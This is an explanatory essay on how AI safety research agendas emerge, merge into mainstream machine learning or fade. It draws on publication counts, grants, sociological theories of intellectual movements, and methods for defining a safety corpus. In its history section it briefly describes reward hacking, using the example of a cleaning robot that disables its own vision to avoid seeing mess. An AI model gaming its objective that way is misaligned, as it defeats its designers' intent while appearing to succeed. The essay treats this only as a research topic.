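# How research agendas in a young field emerge, merge into the mainstream, or fade: bibliometric and funding evidence from AI safety

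## What it means for a research direction to emerge, be absorbed or fade

A research agenda, or research direction, is a set of papers and people joined by a shared aim or method. It is smaller than a field, which *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines as any recognizably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject. Agendas come and go within a field, sometimes in a few years. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant wants to know if the agenda still attracts researchers. A doctoral student wants to avoid joining an agenda just as its last members leave. A historian may know the current state of an agenda but still need to work out when it changed. All three can use publications, author lists, citations and grants as evidence. Most of the methods come from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications.

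AI safety is, roughly, research aimed at keeping AI systems from doing harm. The field is young enough for researchers to trace its agendas from their beginnings, yet some of those agendas have already merged into the mainstream or faded.

### The three outcomes

For AI safety the mainstream is the general machine-learning community, with its conferences, university groups and company teams.

*Emergence* is sustained growth in an agenda's work and in the number of people from outside the founding group who do it. If five founders double their output but nobody joins them, the agenda has not emerged. To show emergence, an analyst should find papers by people who never wrote with the founders, citations from those newcomers, and grants from more than one funder. The analyst should also compare the agenda's growth with that of the wider field. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected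 6,946 papers from ten AI conferences for 2020 and 20,160 for 2025, so an agenda that almost tripled its output over those years only kept pace with those conferences.

*Absorption* occurs when an agenda's methods spread through the mainstream while its separate name, venues or community lose importance. People with no tie to the founders routinely use the technique, while the workshops and earmarked grants that carried the name dwindle. The spread of methods alone does not amount to absorption. Silva and Oduro found 97.1% of their AI safety papers at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, but safety was gaining its own institutes and funders over the same years. The only other venues in their collection were three ethics conferences, so few of the papers could have come from anywhere else.

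*Fading* means that an agenda loses authors and new work, and its ideas do not continue under another name. It is the hardest outcome to establish because the analyst must show that nobody is still working on the ideas under a different label. It is easy to see that the founders have moved to other topics and that no students replaced them, but ruling out continuation under another label requires a search of the neighbouring literature, which could still miss something.

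### Why a falling count is ambiguous

Two hypothetical agendas, A and B, have the same number of papers published under their names in each of five years, and they receive equal grants. "Outside citations" are citations from authors who have never published under the agenda's name.

| Year | Papers under own name (A and B alike) | Grants naming the agenda, $ million (A and B alike) | A: authors using its methods, any label | B: authors using its methods, any label | A: outside citations | B: outside citations |
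|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3.0 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 52 | 2.7 | 140 | 78 | 110 | 44 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.9 | 230 | 58 | 290 | 38 |
| 4 | 26 | 1.0 | 380 | 37 | 700 | 27 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.4 | 600 | 20 | 1,500 | 17 |

Papers fall by 77% and grants by 87% in both agendas, so these two measures alone can't distinguish absorption from fading. Agenda A has been absorbed. Its methods have nearly seven times as many users as at the start, most of whom see no reason to mention the agenda by name, and outsiders cite its papers more every year. B has faded, losing more than three quarters of its authors. Its outside citations have dropped by more than half, even though the number of papers available to cite, counting from year 1, has grown from 60 to 192.

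The columns that distinguish A from B take more work to fill in than the others. For the author figures, someone has to recognize the method in papers that don't name it. Outside citations are easier to collect, but they can decline even after a direction is absorbed, because people stop citing the source of a technique once it is familiar enough. The conclusion that B faded also depends on how thorough the search was. If 70 of its original 90 authors were pursuing the same aim in year 5 under a new name that the analyst had not thought to search for, the table would look the same even though B was still active.

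Reward modeling, the technique of training a model to predict which outputs people prefer, also appeared to stop while work on it continued under another heading. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post built on one person's log of 323 events, lists its last reward modeling event in 2017. Papers continued until at least 2025 under the heading of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has become a standard way to fine-tune commercial language models. The log covers only what its compiler collected, so a gap in it is weak evidence by itself that a research direction has faded.

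The four kinds of record measure different things. Publication counts measure how many publications in a chosen set of venues fit a chosen description of the topic. Author overlap measures how many authors two groups of papers, or two periods, share. Citations show which earlier work authors choose to acknowledge, including work they dispute or mention only in passing. Grant records show what funders promised or paid, to whom and when.

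Whether to use co-authorship or citation records depends on the question. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) preferred co-authorship, arguing that writing a paper together is direct evidence of engagement, while citations are a noisy signal of intellectual reception. That is a reasonable way to measure how separate the AI safety and ethics communities are. But co-authorship would be a poor test of absorption, because an engineer can use a technique for years without ever meeting its inventors.

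### A short history of AI safety

AI safety in its present sense began largely outside machine learning. In 2005, the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the small non-profit now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to the risks of AI. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to Bostrom and to MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both treated advanced AI as a possible threat to human existence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how researchers with this worry built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Much of their discussion took place on web forums, so a count of journal and conference papers will date the field's beginning too late.

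In 2013 MIRI began working on the mathematics of idealized agents, an agenda called agent foundations. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 produced an open letter, and around the same time the grant-maker Open Philanthropy became the field's first large donor.

The following year six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley restated the subject in terms that a machine-learning audience could work with. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from the poor design of AI systems. It sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong. If the designer writes down the wrong objective, the system may cause harmful side effects, or it may find a way to score well without doing the job (reward hacking), like a cleaning robot that earns reward for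 seeing no mess and so disables its own vision. If the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often, people can check the system only occasionally, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Even with a good objective, the learning process can fail, either because the system tries something disastrous while exploring or because conditions in use differ from those in training (distributional shift).

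In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues wrote that AI accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to invite imprecise speculation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. The paper acknowledged a sizable existing literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, and much less on side effects and reward hacking. A rising count of papers on reward hacking is therefore probably better evidence of when that agenda emerged than a rising count on distributional shift, which may owe little to AI safety.

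Priorities shifted again around 2020 and 2021. Large neural networks, especially language models, had improved so much that many in the field expected strong AI to come from them if it came at all, and donors lost interest in abstract theories of agency. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a trained network, took shape in these years. Two new organizations, the AI company Anthropic and the research non-profit Redwood Research, became important centres of empirical work.

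The number of AI safety institutions began growing rapidly in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Britain and the United States set up government safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists 24 organizations founded in 2024 alone, though its compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. The number of safety papers at conferences, which does not depend on that list, also rose. Silva and Oduro counted 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers in their collection), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

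Anyone who tracked the field by its original institutions would have recorded a decline during this expansion. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, and MIRI gave up research for communications and policy the same year. In 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The dispute over what AI safety is

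Researchers disagree about what belongs to AI safety, so any measure of the field depends on the definition used. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers and found that 68% wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey. This increase may not be evidence of emergence, because the later questionnaire described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions. The paper cautions that differing definitions might account for the change.

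Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out three competing accounts of what counts as AI safety research. Under the *Safety Conception*, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The *Catastrophic Conception* restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The *Engineering Conception* treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs if it applies that discipline's methods, such as hazard identification and risk analysis, to AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception. In practice, the same researchers often treat work on algorithmic bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal, which makes sense only under a narrower definition.

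Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the Safety Conception. They argue that a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's standard projects belong together, and that using it should help reduce harm. The Catastrophic Conception explains this grouping poorly because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no deep tie to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. The Engineering Conception leaves out theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reason to act against people, although that work has been central to the field. A community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they prevent should also reduce harm more than one that excludes some projects in advance.

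Some will object that catastrophic risks would then receive less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would keep whatever priority it earns on its merits. Their reply depends on a research community being able to compare the harm of a biased hiring tool with a small chance of disaster. Someone who doubts this might defend a specialized field precisely because the comparison is so hard.

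Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also favour a broad conception. They fear that defining the field by existential risk shuts out researchers who come to safety from other directions, misleads the public about what the work involves, and provokes resistance among people who reject the forecasts. Their evidence is a review of 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers, in which they found a wide range of work on present systems. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they searched databases for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a search for "robust" will find robustness research whatever its authors think of AI safety. Screening for papers with a stated safety motivation only partly solves this problem, because many engineers want safe products without belonging to any safety community.

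Silva and Oduro instead used the narrow definition for their count because companies' own safety frameworks rely on it, even though they consider it harmful for leaving out racial discrimination. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for the Safety Conception concerns what AI safety ought to mean. A historian or funder tracing what became of an existing community needs to know what the term currently means, and a good argument for widening the field does not make past researchers members of it. The choice of definition can change the totals considerably. *Brainrot* (2026) puts safety at about 12% of papers at leading AI venues in 2025, nearly double Silva and Oduro's share, though the two collections of papers also differ.

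The choice of conception can also change which outcome an analyst reports. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers might perform similar experiments while only one presents the result as a lesson about future systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only the paper with that framing counts. If researchers gradually stopped adding the framing, the count would fall, as A's did in the invented table, even though the experiments continued. The difference is larger for the field as a whole. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the conference papers since 2020 show an outside movement entering machine learning, whereas under the Engineering Conception much of that work was mainstream from the start and so was never absorbed.

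## What sociologists look for when a new field forms

The dispute over whether AI safety entered machine learning from outside is partly about definitions and partly about whether researchers organized, recruited newcomers and met resistance. Sociologists have studied such behaviour in many other fields, and an analyst can use their theories to decide which facts to collect before counting any papers.

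### Intellectual movements

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross combined earlier work on science and ideas with research on social movements to work out when a new line of thought gains adherents, prestige and some institutional stability. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from others in the intellectual community. Resistance is essential because, according to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, people whose ideas nobody disputes need no movement and are just doing what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, which is routine work within accepted assumptions.

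By this test, much of the work on distributional shift never belonged to a movement, because machine-learning researchers were already doing it when AI safety took it up. A movement can also end by succeeding, since it no longer meets the definition once its ideas stop being contentious, even if more people use them than ever. Frickel and Gross expect every movement to be temporary, so an analyst who sees organized activity stop must still work out whether the agenda was absorbed or faded.

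Their theory consists of four propositions about what makes emergence or success more likely, other things being equal.

They propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about the main tendencies of their field. Breaking with accepted practice puts a scholar's reputation at risk, and ambition alone does not explain why anyone would take that risk, so there must also be a real grievance. Established scholars have the freedom and resources to act on their grievances. The example in *R5* is Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the dominant sociologist Talcott Parsons gave rise to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life. Newcomers can also bring grievances. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog essay on the theory, gives the example of women and African American scholars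 who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the prevailing wisdom did not fit their experience.

An analyst would check this proposition by looking up the positions and citation records that early members had before they joined. Later records are unsuitable because a successful agenda can make its founders famous.

The second proposition is that movements do better when conditions give them access to key resources. *R5* names money and opportunities to publish as the two fundamental ones, and adds that members eventually need secure academic posts. Prestige is scarcer than it looks, because people in an intellectual field can attend to only a few positions at a time, so one agenda's success may leave its competitors with too little attention. Junior members, whom an analyst following only the founders will miss, are also a resource because they do much of the routine research,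 run conferences and edit journals.

This proposition is nearly true by definition. If success includes institutional stability, and stability includes permanent jobs, then finding that successful movements had jobs shows very little. An analyst can avoid this circularity by measuring resources and success at different times and from different records, for example by using grants from an agenda's first three years to predict how many outside authors it has in its eighth.

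Third, a movement is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where its members can have sustained contact with potential recruits. Sociologists of protest call these places micromobilization contexts. In science they are laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments, especially those with graduate students. Understanding Society explains that an advocate who gains an influential position in such a place can then bring in colleagues. This recruitment can be checked in newcomers' first papers on the topic, which show whom they wrote with and where. Twelve newcomers from a single laboratory may all stop working on the topic when the laboratory's head moves to another, which is much less likely if the twelve come from eight universities.

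The last proposition is that a movement's success depends on members framing their ideas in ways that resonate with the concerns of people already in the field. Framing includes appeals to how recruits see themselves as thinkers, statements of what the movement stands for, contrasts with rivals, and stories about the movement's origins. Members tell origin stories partly to make the movement look legitimate, so an analyst should check any founding date in a participant's history against dated papers.

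### Differentiation, mobilization and legitimacy

A second theory, from Hambrick and Chen's *New academic fields as social movements* (2005), treats the rise of a whole academic field as a successful social movement with three elements. In *differentiation*, the aspiring community claims that existing fields cannot solve some class of important problems. In *mobilization*, its members use their shared interests, social ties and resources when the political opportunity exists. In *legitimacy-building*, the community wins over the academic establishment, both by intellectual persuasion and by adopting the norms, styles and standards of neighbouring fields.

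They illustrated each element with published histories of agricultural chemistry, artificial intelligence, molecular biology and radio astronomy, and then applied the whole model to strategic management, a field within business research.

Mobilization overlaps heavily with Frickel and Gross's resources and recruiting sites. Hambrick and Chen add the tension between differentiation and legitimacy. A community has to argue that neighbouring fields can't do its work while showing that it meets their standards. If it stresses its differences too much, it becomes isolated, but if it conforms too closely, outsiders wonder why it needs a separate name. An agenda that is being absorbed should therefore show growing legitimacy and shrinking differentiation. This prediction extends Hambrick and Chen's model beyond its purpose, which was to explain how fields arise.

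### Invisible colleges and stages of growth

Two older accounts focus more on who is in touch with whom. Diana Crane's *Invisible Colleges* (1972) describes how a few productive scientists at different institutions keep in contact and so connect separate groups of collaborators. The college is invisible because no department or society corresponds to it. In Crane's account, a research area grows slowly at first, then quickly while such a network recruits, then slowly again as the area's main problems are solved or lose their appeal.

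Nicholas Mullins, in *Theories and Theory Groups in Contemporary American Sociology* (1973), divided a field's growth into four stages. In the normal stage, scattered individuals work on similar problems. In the network stage, they begin to communicate mainly with one another, and in the cluster stage, they gather with their students at a few institutions. In the specialty stage, they disperse into ordinary jobs elsewhere as the topic becomes a routine part of the discipline.

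A simple measure based on Mullins's stages is the share of an agenda's authors who work at its two largest institutions. Suppose an agenda starts with ten authors at ten universities, so any two universities account for 20% of them. Some years later it has 20 authors, 14 of them at two institutions, and the share is 70%. Later still it has 75 authors, 15 of them at the two largest institutions, and the share is 20% again. Because the share is the same at the first and last stages, the analyst also needs the number of authors to distinguish them. The closure of a founding institute is similarly ambiguous, since the agenda may have collapsed or the institute's students may already have found work elsewhere.

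### Signs to check in the records

None of these theories comes with a ready-made set of indicators, so the table below matches their main ideas to signs that would appear in publications, author lists and grants.

| Condition or stage | Publications and citations | Authors | Grants and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints by senior insiders | Position papers and open letters that criticize the field's usual approach | Posts and citations that early members had before joining | Established researchers seek money outside their old topic |
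| Resources | Acceptances at venues that members do not run | Members who keep publishing after their first contract ends | Number of separate funders; permanent posts; access to equipment |
| Recruiting sites | Workshops and doctoral theses on the topic | Newcomers' first co-authors and institutions | Fellowships, retreats and summer schools |
| Framing | Different wording for different audiences | Authors from the intended audience who take up the wording | Funding calls that repeat the agenda's terms |
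| Differentiation | Separate journals, workshops and keywords | Members who write mainly with one another | Programmes reserved for the agenda |
| Legitimacy | Papers in established venues; citations from outsiders | Members with posts in ordinary departments | Grants from general science funders |
| Invisible college | Separate groups that cite the same few works | A few prolific authors who link those groups | Money for meetings and visits |
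| Cluster | A run of papers from one or two places | A rising share of authors at the largest institutions | Grants concentrated on few recipients |
| Specialty | Textbooks and review articles | Many authors, with a falling share at the largest institutions | Job advertisements that name the topic |

The signs should change at different times. Experienced researchers can keep publishing for years after students stop joining them, so recruitment should fall before the paper count does. A drop in newcomers is therefore a useful early warning that an agenda is fading. When an agenda is being absorbed into the mainstream, newcomers keep arriving, but fewer of them write with the original members or attend the original workshops.

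### AI safety as a movement

MIRI took an early interest in this literature. In 2014 it published *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* on its website, an interview in which Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the organization, summarized the theory and asked who outside sociology might use it. Frickel thought the most obvious users were academic experts who want to change the direction of research in their field. He said the theory was still under development as a recipe.

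The interview never mentions AI, and it isn't evidence that MIRI acted on anything in it. But it is a reason to interpret the signs of a new field carefully, because people who have read that framing and recruitment bring success may work on both deliberately. A burst of workshops would then be better evidence of the members' effort than of whether they had persuaded anyone outside.

Of the four propositions, the one about senior insiders fits the field's origins poorly. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had standing in machine learning when they began. They look more like outsiders whose concerns machine-learning researchers did not share. The proposition fits 2016 better, when machine-learning researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". If insiders' status is what matters, the number of safety papers at machine-learning conferences should have started to rise after 2016, and the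 previous decade of activity should have had little effect on it. Silva and Oduro's counts begin in 2020, too late to test this.

The field's early money came mostly from philanthropy, which makes it unusually vulnerable to the loss of a single donor. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, made grants to many AI safety projects and organizations, then dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived. An analyst with only that fund's records would have seen support vanish shortly before the number of safety papers counted by Silva and Oduro more than tripled in a single year. The theory concerns access to resources in general, so the analyst has to add up the money from all funders before testing it.

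Muehlhauser also lists rare equipment and data among the key resources. In AI safety, access to these now depends largely on who employs the researcher. Transformer points out that less than ten years ago, an academic could afford the handful of graphics processors needed to train a language model. The most capable models now need far more computing power, and companies control most of it. An agenda that depends on studying such models can stall, even with plenty of grant money, if no company gives its researchers access.

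Ordinary records are weakest on recruitment. A computer science student may join a reading group, follow the debate on web forums, take career advice from people in the community and go to work at a technology company before publishing anything. Four activities hold the community together: building it online through forums and career advising, forecasting the progress of AI, writing research papers, and running prize competitions. Only the papers are sure to appear in a bibliographic database. Forum accounts, lists of fellows and prize entries would show newcomers earlier, though many forum users never do research.

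These activities also make the group more than a set of co-authors. Sociologists use the term *epistemic community* for people who share both values and methods of producing knowledge. Many members of this community hold ideas from effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources, and from longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight. Someone may adopt a safety technique without holding either idea, so more people using the technique does not by itself mean the epistemic community has grown.

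The framing proposition has the clearest support, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shifted the focus from superintelligence to accidents, which is close to what Frickel and Gross would advise. But neural networks were improving rapidly in the same period, and better models would have drawn attention to their failures whatever those failures were called. To separate the two effects, one could compare researchers who cite the paper and use its vocabulary with researchers who work on the same failures but do neither. If both groups grew equally fast, framing probably contributed little.

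In Hambrick and Chen's terms, AI safety began with strong differentiation and weak legitimacy. According to Transformer, its members shed academia's baggage, and perhaps some of its strengths, by working outside universities. The field has since gained legitimacy through acceptance at mainstream conferences, but its new institutes and funders have kept it distinct, so as a whole it does not yet fit the expected pattern of absorption.

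AI safety may not need to become a separate discipline. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper in sociology, treats it as a "space between fields" where universities, companies, non-profits and governments collaborate and exchange resources. Its evidence is a selected sample of technical experiments, a map of collaborations within a chosen set of publications, and AI safety job advertisements. The map shows people with mixed credentials connecting academic and commercial institutions. On this view, the field's ambiguities are productive and should not be read as immaturity.

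If that is right, the absence of AI safety departments is weak evidence about the field's health, and the presence of people who move between sectors is better evidence. But the map can't establish how common such people are, because the researchers chose its publications for a purpose, and another selection might include fewer of these people.

Other fields have started between disciplines and then become established. Understanding Society's *The sociology of scientific discipline formation* describes Frickel's book on genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals damage genes. Geneticists led the campaign to establish the field, but the scientists involved had trained in more than thirty disciplines and departments and worked in universities, government and industry. They achieved less than some of them had hoped, but they left behind institutions, professional roles and laboratory practices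 under the new name. A field whose researchers have mixed credentials could therefore either remain between disciplines or become a discipline of its own.

### What the failures would show

The main objection to these theories is that they rest largely on fields that succeeded. All five of Hambrick and Chen's fields became established, as did genetic toxicology. Even if every successful field had senior backers, the failed ones may have had them too.

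Studying only successful agendas can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers launched 100 agendas, of which 20 succeeded and 80 failed. Senior insiders backed 18 of the successes and 60 of the failures. Early recruits from several institutions joined 16 of the successes and 16 of the failures. Anyone who studied only the successes would think senior backing was the better sign, since 90% of them had it and only 80% had early recruits. But across all 100 agendas, only 23% of those with senior backing succeeded (18 of 78), compared with 50% of those with early recruits (16 of 32).

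The strength of a sign depends on a ratio:

Rate of the sign among successes ÷ rate of the sign among failures

This ratio, whose denominator comes entirely from the failures, is 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2 for senior backing and 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4 for early recruits. Multiplying the starting odds of success by the ratio gives the new odds. The starting odds here are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, so early recruits raise them to even and senior backing barely changes them.

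Frickel and Gross can partly answer this objection, because they illustrated their argument with both positive and negative cases. Understanding Society notes that they deliberately emphasized failed movements, because failures help in judging what would have happened under other conditions. But cases picked to illustrate a theory can't show how often a condition occurs among all attempts. Muehlhauser describes their propositions as a promising starting point that no comprehensive analysis has yet backed.

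Frickel told Muehlhauser that single case studies reveal relatively little about the broader forces behind movements, and that he wanted explicitly comparative work. Most of the follow-up research he described had extended the theory, for instance to the role of emotions or of outside social movements, rather than challenged it. Nine years of steadily rising citations were therefore better evidence of the theory's appeal than of its accuracy.

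Another criticism, made in Understanding Society, is that the propositions list conditions that help movements along but say little about how those conditions worked in particular cases. The sociologist Charles Tilly had made the same complaint about studies of political protest. For example, finding that a grant came before a rise in papers satisfies the proposition about resources. To show the mechanism, an analyst would also have to find that the grant paid people who then wrote those papers or trained the people who did.

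The theories also give little weight to the quality of the ideas. Frickel said in the interview that new ideas are necessary but insufficient, and that ideas win when their champions organize support for them. But an agenda can also lose its authors because its central claim turned out to be false or because somebody solved the problem. Either case would produce much the same signs in the table as a failure to organize, and only reading the papers can distinguish these explanations.

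Frickel hoped to study how intellectual movements decline as well as how they emerge. Scholars of protest had coded decades of newspaper reports by type of event, turnout, duration and the authorities' response, and found that protests come in waves. He suspected that new fields in the social sciences do too, with social psychology and criminology appearing in the 1930s and women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. But he found it difficult to identify movements systematically across disciplines and long periods. He thought that publication data and topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they share, might help.

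The problem is easier to handle for a single field, because the analyst can start from attempts instead of outcomes. Some protest researchers did this by choosing communities that faced a risky industrial project and then checking which of them mobilized. For AI safety, the analyst could list agendas as of a fixed date, using grant applications (including rejected ones), workshop proposals or published lists of open problems, and then follow every agenda for the same number of years. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" provides a very small list of this kind, with five problems published in 2016, before anyone knew which would prosper. But it includes only problems that would make sense to machine-learning researchers, so it leaves out the agendas most likely to meet resistance.

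## Deciding which work belongs to the field

To follow every agenda on a dated list, an analyst needs a rule for deciding which papers count. The documents a study counts are its corpus. To build one, the analyst has to decide where to search for documents and which ones to accept.

Deciding which papers belong to the field is harder for AI safety than for AI as a whole. *Identifying AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers keyword searches, subject labels, a trained classifier and citation clusters as ways to find AI papers. Authors who post preprints on arXiv label them with subjects such as artificial intelligence or computer vision, and a classifier can learn from those labels. The leading repositories have no such label for AI safety, so everyone who counts AI safety papers has had to devise a rule for which ones to include.

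### Precision and recall

A rule can accept papers that don't belong, and it can miss papers that do. Precision and recall measure these two errors:

Precision = accepted papers that belong ÷ all accepted papers

Recall = accepted papers that belong ÷ all papers that belong

Suppose 100 papers in a set of 1,000 belong to the field, and a search accepts 120 papers, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80 ÷ 120 = 67% and its recall is 80 ÷ 100 = 80%. The total is only 20 too high because the 20 papers the search missed offset half of the 40 it wrongly accepted. If both precision and recall are known, multiplying the total by precision and dividing by recall corrects it, which here gives 120 × 0.667 ÷ 0.80 = 100. The correction doesn't identify the 40 wrongly accepted papers, so any list of authors or citations drawn from the 120 will still include entries from those papers.

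Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Reading a sample of the accepted papers is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall requires searching the rejected papers, where papers that belong are rare. If 1% of 60,000 rejected papers belonged, the corpus would be missing 600 papers, and someone who read 200 of the rejected papers at random would have a 13% chance of finding none of them.

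### Keywords

A keyword search takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it. Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of the two fields, asked two graduate researchers to review the lists, and then searched 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues for 2020 to 2025. Some of the terms, such as "corrigibility" (the property of a system that lets people correct it or switch it off), are rare outside AI safety, while others, such as "testing" and "validation", are common throughout machine learning.

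When Roytburg and Miller tested the safety terms on 225 hand-labelled papers, the terms matched 91% of the safety papers. That figure probably overstates recall, because the papers came from the same surveys as the terms. Work that describes an old concern in new vocabulary was unlikely to be included in the test.

The safety terms also matched 41% of the papers from outside the category. The rate can't be that high for ordinary machine-learning papers, because only 13% of papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, matched any term on either list. Most of the false positives were therefore probably ethics papers, which share words such as "explainability" with the safety literature.

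Across the whole collection, 11,831 papers matched at least one term. Roytburg and Miller gave the title and abstract of each to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. The model kept 6,442 papers. If its classifications were right, the keywords alone had a precision of 54%. The model kept 97% of the matches at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, but only 35% of those in the main archive of language-processing papers. A raw keyword count would therefore overstate how much safety and ethics work appears in language processing compared with FAccT.

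Keyword searches work best for an agenda with a distinctive name that its members always use. They are least suitable for detecting absorption. In the invented example of two shrinking agendas, a search for agenda A's name would have missed most of its later users.

### Citation clusters

Papers on the same problem tend to cite one another even when they use different words. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) relied on this to find work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups research papers into clusters by their citation links.

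The researchers began with a short list of keywords, leaving out "distributional shift" because the term is common across much of machine learning. They found 42 clusters of papers in which at least 5% contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13 clusters that appeared to focus on safety. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the sampled papers were relevant. Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers.

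Toner and Acharya estimated the relevant share of every cluster. Multiplying each selected cluster's size by its share and adding the results gives about 12,700 relevant papers, a precision of 84%. The brief gives conflicting shares for two of the reward-learning clusters. The share for one is 81% in the main text but 56% in an appendix, and using the appendix figures would lower the overall precision to about 81%. The five discarded clusters contained only about 530 relevant papers by the same calculation.

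The larger risk is missing relevant work in clusters outside the list of 42. Toner and Acharya give the example of reward-learning papers that might sit in a cluster about ordinary reinforcement learning. They also found a cluster on the risks and future of AI that mixed philosophy and futurism with a little technical work, and they described it separately because it did not fit their three topics. The main count of 15,197 therefore leaves out that cluster's second most-cited publication, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

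Clusters help analysts find work whose vocabulary they don't know, but they are poor for following a small agenda, which may never have enough papers to form its own cluster. Clusters also change between editions of a map. CSET updated its map before the brief came out, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form, so Toner and Acharya listed the nearest equivalents. An agenda that seems to vanish between editions may only have moved to a different cluster.

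### A trained classifier

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes data on research trends, built one for AI safety. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. They then wrote 83 labelling functions, simple rules that each cast a rough vote on an article, for instance because its title contains a certain phrase. Software combined the votes into provisional labels for these articles and 15,000 others that nobody had read, and ETO trained a statistical model on those labels. On labelled articles, the finished classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%.

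These figures may not hold for the wider literature. ETO drew some of its test articles from conferences and workshops with a safety focus, so the test set probably had a higher share of safety work than AI research as a whole. Precision falls when safety articles are rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. For example, a classifier that finds 80% of safety articles and wrongly accepts 1% of the others has a precision of 95% if 20% of articles concern safety, but only 62% if 2% do.

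The labels were also uncertain. Other CSET researchers, who knew the subject and had the same written definition, independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the original labels only 75% of the time.

Some of the labelling functions used publication year as a clue, which ETO thought would help separate safety work from other work. If these functions treat recent articles as more likely to concern safety, they could account for some of the growth in the final count. Retraining the classifier without the year-based functions would show how much.

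### A language model with written definitions

Silva and Oduro gave a language model their definitions in plain words and had it read every title and abstract. They didn't rely on keywords because a word's meaning depends on its context. For example, "alignment" can refer to matching up two images, and "bias" can be a statistical term.

They collected 69,344 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences from 2020 to 2025 and dropped 54 that had no usable abstract. Of the remaining 69,290, 76.5% came from four machine-learning conferences, 21.1% from three on language processing and 2.5% from three on ethics. They left out workshops, demonstrations, tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and *Findings*, a series for language-processing papers accepted by reviewers but not included in the main programme.

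The DeepSeek model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, general machine learning, or reliability and explanation. The safety class covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Written rules settle borderline cases. Interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even when it studies only a toy model, while explanations for people affected by a decision count as ethics. Research on resisting adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a system fail) counts as reliability if the system is a narrow image classifier, and as safety if it is a large language model.

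This last rule affects any measurement of growth. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and language models in 2025 enters the safety count by switching models, even if their aim and method stayed the same. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and adversarial robustness together make up a quarter of the papers Silva and Oduro count as safety research. Some of the growth in these two areas may reflect machine learning's general move to language models.

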